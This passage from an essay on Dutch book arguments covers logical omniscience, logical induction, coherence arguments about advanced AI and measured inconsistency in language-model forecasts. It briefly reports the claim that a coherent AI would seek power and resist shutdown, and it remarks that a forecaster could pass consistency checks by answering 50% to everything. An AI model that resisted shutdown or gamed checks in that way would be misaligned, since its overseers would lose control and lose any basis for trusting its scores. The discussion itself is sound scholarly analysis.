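All of these defences work best when the person can see that two descriptions fit the same bet. The bettor on a distant digit of π could not see this. Suppose she now bets on the statement that the digit is even. A person who can't compute the digit is half confident that it is even and half confident that it is odd.

Her prices pass Skyrms's coin test. If heads gives her a $100 bet on "even" and tails a $100 bet on "odd", the arrangement is worth $50 to her whether she starts from the coin or from the digit. If she had valued the two bets at $50 and $40, it would have been worth $45 starting from the coin and $50 starting from the digit. The test therefore detects prices that don't add up to $100, but not doubt about a necessary truth.

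She has two prices for the same thing only if, when the digit is in fact even, a $100 bet on "even" is the same thing as a certain $100. Skyrms does hold that a contract which pays a pound of gold no matter what is worth a pound of gold. But he uses truth-functional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", to explain when two descriptions are equivalent, and this logic doesn't determine the digits of π. Even within this logic, a person could miss an equivalence, since a truth table for a sentence built from a hundred simple statements has about 10³⁰ rows. Hájek asks whether such a person is guilty of inconsistency, "a sin of commission", or only lacks logical omniscience, the knowledge of every logical truth. He suggests that the difference might not matter in the end, since both fall short of an ideal. But it matters a good deal to Kennedy and Chihara's objection, which is about whether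 someone who hasn't found the proof is irrational.

Susan Vineberg, in *The Notion of Consistency for Partial Belief* (2001), doubts that the two-price diagnosis covers even simple tautologies. A person who values a $100 bet on "it will rain or it will not rain" at $90 has set the price too low, but she has set only one price. Armendt could answer that she surely values a certain $100 at $100. She then has a divided mind if she recognises that the bet is a certain $100, but if she doesn't, she has misunderstood the bet.

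Vineberg also objects that a person can be half confident in the undecided statement while knowing that 0.5 cannot be its fair quotient. She knows that one side of a bet at 0.5 is certain to gain, though not which side. Howson and Urbach proposed that her degree of belief is the quotient she thinks fair, so on their account it could not be 0.5. They could instead call a bet fair when neither side has an advantage as far as she can tell, which would allow 0.5. But a guaranteed loss would then no longer show that a quotient is unfair, so their argument wouldn't apply to logical truths she hasn't recognised.

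Under Christensen's third step, 0.5 is defective if "logically guaranteed" covers arithmetic, and under his fourth, so is her confidence of one half. Yet she has no better degree of belief available, and hers is defective only compared with that of someone who has done the calculation.

The digit example removes one difficulty for Schwarz's argument, because a single bet is enough for a sure loss and there are no separate bets to add up. Suppose Y is 50% confident that the digit is even and pays $50 for a bet that returns $100 if it is. If the digit is odd, she was bound to lose $50. But Schwarz calls this irrational because a person who wants money shouldn't *knowingly* make a transaction that is bound to lose it, and Y doesn't know that she is making one.

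### Logical omniscience and limited traders

Howson replied to Chihara that Bayesian theory, which models rational degrees of belief as probabilities, presupposes logical omniscience no more than deductive logic does. Gottlob Frege's axioms for arithmetic support the comparison. They were inconsistent when he published them in 1893, but nobody knew until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction. Logicians call the axioms inconsistent without implying that Frege should have been able to tell. Similarly, one can call a degree of belief of 0.5 in a logical truth incoherent without implying that anyone could have done better. This defence preserves the laws of probability as a standard of consistency, but it gives up the claim Kennedy and Chihara disputed, which is that anyone who breaks those laws is irrational.

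Scott Garrabrant and colleagues changed the standard itself in *Logical Induction* (2016). They kept the idea that good degrees of belief should resist exploitation, but limited how much computing the exploiter can do. Their criterion describes an imaginary market in mathematical statements:

1. Each day, a program that searches for proofs adds to a growing list of proved sentences.
2. Each day, the algorithm under examination publishes prices between 0 and 1 for sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its price serves as the algorithm's degree of belief.
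3. A trader is a program that buys and sells shares at these prices. On day *n* it must work out its orders in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its orders may depend on the prices, but a tiny change in a price may not make them jump.
4. Each day, one calculates the trader's total gain or loss under every assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences that truth-functional logic still allows, given the list of proved sentences.
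5. The trader exploits the market if these totals, over all days, never fall below some fixed limit but rise without limit.
6. The algorithm satisfies the criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no such trader exploits it.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm satisfying the criterion exists. The ban on jumps in step 3 is important for the proof because it lets the algorithm find, each day, prices at which the traders it is guarding against can together make almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

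Under this criterion a single sure loss is harmless. If the price of "the digit is even" is 0.5 and a trader happens to buy a share when the sentence is true, it gains only 50 cents, not an unlimited amount. To exploit the market, it would have to keep winning on more and more distant digits, which requires a pattern that a fast program can find. If there is no such pattern, the prices of these sentences approach 0.5, and the prices of the corresponding sentences with "less than 8" approach 0.8. If the algorithm kept pricing the "less than 8" sentences at 0.3, a trader could gain an average of 50 cents a share by always buying them, and it could limit its risk by betting small amounts until the earlier digits had been computed. The criterion therefore counts against always pricing these sentences at 0.3 but not against always pricing them at 0.8, whereas an opponent who already knew the digit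 could make a Dutch book at either price.

Davidson and Pargetter protected the bettor by limiting what her opponent knows. The logical induction criterion instead limits the opponent's computing time, so prices can break the laws of probability on any given day, although they obey them in the limit. An opponent with unlimited computing power could still make a Dutch book in the meantime. A logical inductor also remains one if its prices change on any finite number of days. The criterion applies to a method of setting prices over an endless series of days, so it can't settle whether a bettor who posts odds on one digit only once should have posted 0.8 or 0.3.

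## Whether a capable AI must have beliefs that obey the laws of probability

De Finetti used sure losses to work out what a rational person may believe, but some writers on artificial intelligence use them to predict what a machine will do. These writers need to show only that incoherent degrees of belief cause losses and that a capable AI would get rid of anything that caused such losses, not that incoherence is irrational.

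### The argument from exploitation

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, listed tendencies he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. He argued that a system able to improve itself would clarify its goals, represent them as a utility function (a score for how much it values each outcome), and come close to the rational behaviour that economists describe. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gave a longer version for readers who wonder why an AI would reason with probabilities at all. He argued that an agent that doesn't will follow "dominated" strategies, which do strictly worse than some other available strategy.

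Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument in order to reject its first premise:

1. According to certain theorems, an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So one will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI as maximising expected utility.

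Proponents typically add that such an AI would probably seek power and resources and resist attempts to shut it down. An expected utility maximiser picks the option with the highest average value, weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. It therefore needs both probabilities and utilities, and the argument for each appeals to a different kind of loss.

### Losses from beliefs and losses from preferences

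Yudkowsky imagines an agent that gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. Someone offers it a trade: in exchange for one apple, it will get 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails. The agent values this offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it gives up one apple for a guaranteed 0.8. An agent whose probabilities added up to 0.9 would refuse to trade one apple for 1.1 apples on heads and 1.1 on tails, because it would value that guaranteed 1.1 at only 0.99.

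A slightly longer Dutch book supports the rule for conditional probability, Pr(*A* and *B*) = Pr(*A*) × Pr(*B* given *A*). Suppose an agent will buy or sell any number of three kinds of ticket, each paying $1 if it wins. (The prices are Yudkowsky's; the rain and the match are illustrative additions.) A ticket on rain costs 60 cents. A ticket on the match being cancelled if it rains costs 70 cents, with a refund if it stays dry. A ticket on both rain and a cancelled match costs 20 cents, although under the rule it should cost 60% of 70 cents, or 42 cents. A bookie sells the agent ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third.

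| Outcome | Bookie's result on rain tickets | On conditional tickets | On combined tickets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | +$6 | $0 | −$2 | +$4 |
| Rain, match goes ahead | −$4 | +$7 | −$2 | +$1 |
| Rain, match cancelled | −$4 | −$3 | +$8 | +$1 |

The argument about preferences relies on money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent makes willingly but that leave it where it started, only poorer. Yudkowsky's example is a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accepts a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom. He ends up with the slice he began with and one penny less, regardless of how likely he thinks anything is.

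Chance can play a part in a money pump even when the agent's probabilities are faultless. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is just the first pair with every chance of winning halved. Yudkowsky supposes that a coin toss decides whether such a person gets to play at all, and that a switch, now set to the certain million, decides for which prize. Before the toss she pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lets her play, she pays another penny to move it back. She is two cents down, and her degrees of belief were coherent throughout. (If she had foreseen the second payment, she could have saved herself the first.)

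Kennedy and Chihara's critique applies directly only to losses caused by an agent's beliefs. Neither Yudkowsky nor Thornley cites their paper, so applying it to AI depends on premises that the two debates share, mainly that an agent's bets reveal its degrees of belief and that a possible loss counts against those beliefs.

### An AI with no bookie

An AI with incoherent betting quotients, like a person with them, may never meet anyone able to exploit it. Even Yudkowsky's simple apple trade works only if the agent doesn't notice that it will get 0.8 apples either way.

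Defenders of the argument can reply that ordinary life sometimes causes the same kind of loss without a bookie. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Omohundro about someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. This person will waste a lot of time on taxi rides, even if no driver tries to exploit them. A similar case can be made for beliefs. Suppose an AI that manages an outdoor market believes to degree 0.4 that it will rain and to degree 0.4 that it will not. An awning that costs $45 would save $100 if it rains, and $45 worth of ice would save $100 if it stays dry. The AI values each purchase at $40 and makes neither, although together they would cost $90 and save $100 in any weather.

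Incoherent degrees of belief can cost an AI a sure $10 even without an opponent, but only when the right pair of choices comes up and the AI considers them one at a time. The Dutch book theorem doesn't show how often this happens, which is an empirical question.

### Coherent odds without coherent beliefs

The racetrack bookmaker had coherent beliefs but profited from incoherent odds. An AI could instead have incoherent beliefs and post coherent odds, like the person who believed in rain and in no rain to degree 0.4 each but posted 0.5 for each. A short program could rescale the AI's estimates in this way just before the AI posted them.

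Yudkowsky is careful about this when he discusses utilities. He describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If no other way of spending the money would save more lives, Robert's choices fit some consistent price for a life. Suppose he took every option that cost less than $500,000 a life and rejected every option that cost more than $600,000. If he had no options in between, his choices fit a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000, and he may never have thought of a price at all. Yudkowsky concludes only that one can view Robert *as if* he had a price.

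The same caution should apply to probabilities. An "as if" conclusion may be enough for someone who only wants to predict what an AI will do. It is less useful to someone who wants to know how confident the AI is, because that requires inferring belief from odds, the step Kennedy and Chihara disputed.

### Statements the AI cannot yet decide

Any AI has limited computing power, so it will sometimes be in the position of the bettor on a distant digit of π. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. A commenter on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an introduction written for the LessWrong forum, showed that the difficulty arises even in elementary logic. Suppose an AI sells $1 bets on *n* statements of the form "*p* and not *q* and *r*", each paying *n* + 1 dollars if its statement is true. Someone who buys all the bets spends *n* dollars and makes a profit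 if at least one statement is true. The purchase is therefore a Dutch book exactly when at least one statement has to be true, whatever the facts. No known algorithm can check this for every such list in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

An AI therefore can't count on finding all the incoherence in its own prices, but neither can its opponent. Yudkowsky argues from this that if a powerful AI is going in circles because avoiding them is too hard to compute, people won't be able to see the circles either, so the AI will look coherent to them. That is plausible, but it makes coherence relative to the observer. A second AI with more computing power, or one that had worked on the same problem for longer, might see the circles and profit from them.

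In a footnote, Yudkowsky also says that buying and selling bets at the same price is a bad idea in real life, because the other party may know more. If someone who knows more wants to buy a bet on a statement, that is evidence the statement is true. The bettor on π faced such an opponent, and under the rules of the forced betting situation, she had to buy and sell at the same price.

An AI has more freedom if it can set separate prices for buying and selling a bet. Suppose it will pay at most $40 for a $100 bet on rain and sell one for no less than $60, and has the same two prices for no rain. A bookie who buys both bets from it pays at least $120 for a certain $100, and one who sells it both receives at most $80 and has to pay out $100. The AI is safe from a Dutch book even though it has no single betting quotient for rain, so an agent doesn't need a precise degree of belief to be safe.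 Another commenter on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* notes that Dutch book arguments for agents of this kind lead to weaker rules than the laws of probability. The gap between the prices doesn't protect the AI from someone who already knows whether it will rain, unless the gap is so wide that the AI is in effect refusing to bet. And if the AI judges every offer separately, it will still miss the awning and the ice.

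### What training can correct

The best reply to these points is that outside pressures shape an AI system's habits. Developers grade systems on results, and a system that keeps undoing its own work gets worse results. Customers prefer systems that waste less. A system that detects a conflict between two of its estimates may also correct it without help.

This pressure could work through forecasting, without any bets. Suppose developers grade forecasts by the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasts of 0.4 for rain and 0.4 for no rain have a total score of 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 whether or not it rains, while 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50. Lower scores are better, so the incoherent pair is certain to do worse, but the developers have to grade both forecasts to see this.

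Now suppose they grade a system on whether many distant digits of π are less than 8, and that it can't compute the digits. If eight digits in ten are less than 8, its average score depends on its forecast as follows:

| Forecast for every digit | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.20 |

The system does best by forecasting 0.8, whereas the bettor who faced a knowing opponent did best by posting 1 whenever her degree of belief was above one half. Training on scores of this kind therefore corrects bad estimates without removing reasonable doubt about undecided statements. The training would favour certainty only if the system later learned to compute the digits, because it could then bring its score down to zero.

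All this supports the claim that an AI's forecasts and choices will tend towards coherence in the kinds of situation where incoherence has put it at a disadvantage. *AI prediction case study 5* makes a similar point against Omohundro, arguing that the expected utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximiser. Omohundro accepts that real agents can only be approximately rational.

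Concluding that a system has coherent beliefs also requires assuming that coherent estimates are the easiest way for it to produce coherent answers. That seems likely if the questions are varied enough, since patching each group of related questions separately would be unwieldy. It is much less likely if the developers test only a few simple patterns.

### Whether preferences must fit expected utility

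Even if the argument about probabilities succeeded, it would leave the AI's preferences open. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), argued that having to fit a utility function doesn't constrain behaviour at all. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that gives the highest value to exactly that series of twitches. Grace (2021), in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates the point with an air traveller who pays to go away and then pays to come home. She is back where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted the trip. The diner may likewise have wanted to swap pizzas.

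Grace herself thinks there is still a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, as her title indicates. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. A defender can add that training on outcomes would remove a preference for going in pointless circles. This is a good answer, but it relies on facts about training rather than on a theorem.

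Shah's point also makes it harder to infer beliefs from behaviour. If we can attribute any desires to the AI that runs the market, it might have turned down the awning and the ice because it dislikes clutter. We can infer incoherent degrees of belief from its refusals only if we already know that it cares about the money. Schwarz avoided this problem by stipulating that his second agent cared about nothing else, but we can't stipulate that about an AI that someone has built.

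Thornley attacks the first premise of the argument. He examines the theorems that its proponents cite and finds that none of them links dominated strategies to expected utility in the required way. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem states that one can represent an agent as an expected utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it does not concern dominated strategies.

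Thornley most doubts the completeness axiom, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has a "preferential gap", and her preferences are incomplete.

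In a money pump, she might swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, since she has no preference between the options in either trade. But her preferences don't require her to make both swaps. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option one likes less than something one has already turned down. Under this policy, she keeps the album once she has given up the egg. He argues that an agent following this policy is safe from every money pump for completeness and never has to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. If it can't foresee them, he says, one can blame a loss on its lack of knowledge or reasoning ability rather than on its preferences. Kennedy and Chihara treated the bettor's loss on the undecided statement in much the same way.

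Shah replied in a comment on Thornley's essay that every theorem has assumptions, and that it's unreasonable to expect an informal summary to list them all. He offered a small theorem: if an agent always has a price for moving from one state of the world to another, and nobody can pump money from it, then its preferences aren't cyclic. Thornley answered that this rules out cycles but doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility. Shah acknowledged that his theorem assumes completeness, and the two ended up agreeing on the mathematics and differing mainly on whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. Shah thinks theorems of this kind can't establish the danger from AI by themselves. One also has to argue that an AI will have goals, and he thinks there are plausible arguments for this.

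### Measuring incoherence in language models

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used the Dutch book to measure the consistency of language models' forecasts. They asked models for the probabilities of logically related events in separate questions, then calculated the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against the answers.

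The trader deals with an imaginary market that starts at the model's forecasts. Moving the price of a statement from *p* to *p′* earns log *p′* − log *p* dollars if the statement is true and log(1 − *p′*) − log(1 − *p*) dollars if it is false. The score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For forecasts *a* and *b* on a statement and its negation, it is

−2 log(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

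Coherent forecasts score zero. The pair 0.4 and 0.4 scores about 0.04, because the trader can move both prices to 0.5 and gain four cents whatever happens. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. They allowed some tolerance because a model's answers vary from run to run, and giving a candidate a 48% chance in one run and 50% in the next is no reason to discard a forecaster. The score is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, just as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but they score nearly 0.06.

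The team tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, on questions from forecasting websites and questions generated from news articles. There were ten kinds of check, and most models faced 5,000 groups of related questions. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed often:

| Check | Rule | Failures on website questions | Failures on news questions |
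|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Forecasts for *A* and not-*A* add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | If *A* implies *B*, the forecast for *A* is no higher | 27% | 18% |
| Conditional | Pr(*A*) × Pr(*B* given *A*) = Pr(*A* and *B*) | 41% | 66% |

These rates describe a 2024 model and don't show how the much stronger models of 2026 would do. They also concern everyday events with simple logical links, so o1-mini had no hard proof to find, unlike the bettor on π. The paraphrase failures look like Ramsey's case of a choice that depends on the wording of the options. But some of them may only be variation between runs, which is closer to Hájek's inconsistent chef than to a divided mind.

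Coherence was somewhat correlated with accuracy. Among forecasters that beat random guessing, the correlation between the average arbitrage score over all ten checks and the Brier score was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. For the conditional check alone it was 0.92 and 0.71, but for negation it was 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the correlation to stronger models doing better at both tasks, and caution that they tested a limited selection.

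They also tried to make a forecaster coherent by adjusting its forecasts afterwards. Their program took GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for a group of related questions, calculated the prices a trader would move them to, and used those as the new forecasts. Repeating this for negation and paraphrase made the forecasts more coherent on those two checks, but it didn't reliably improve them on other checks or make them more accurate. A forecaster could pass both checks more easily by answering 50% to every question.
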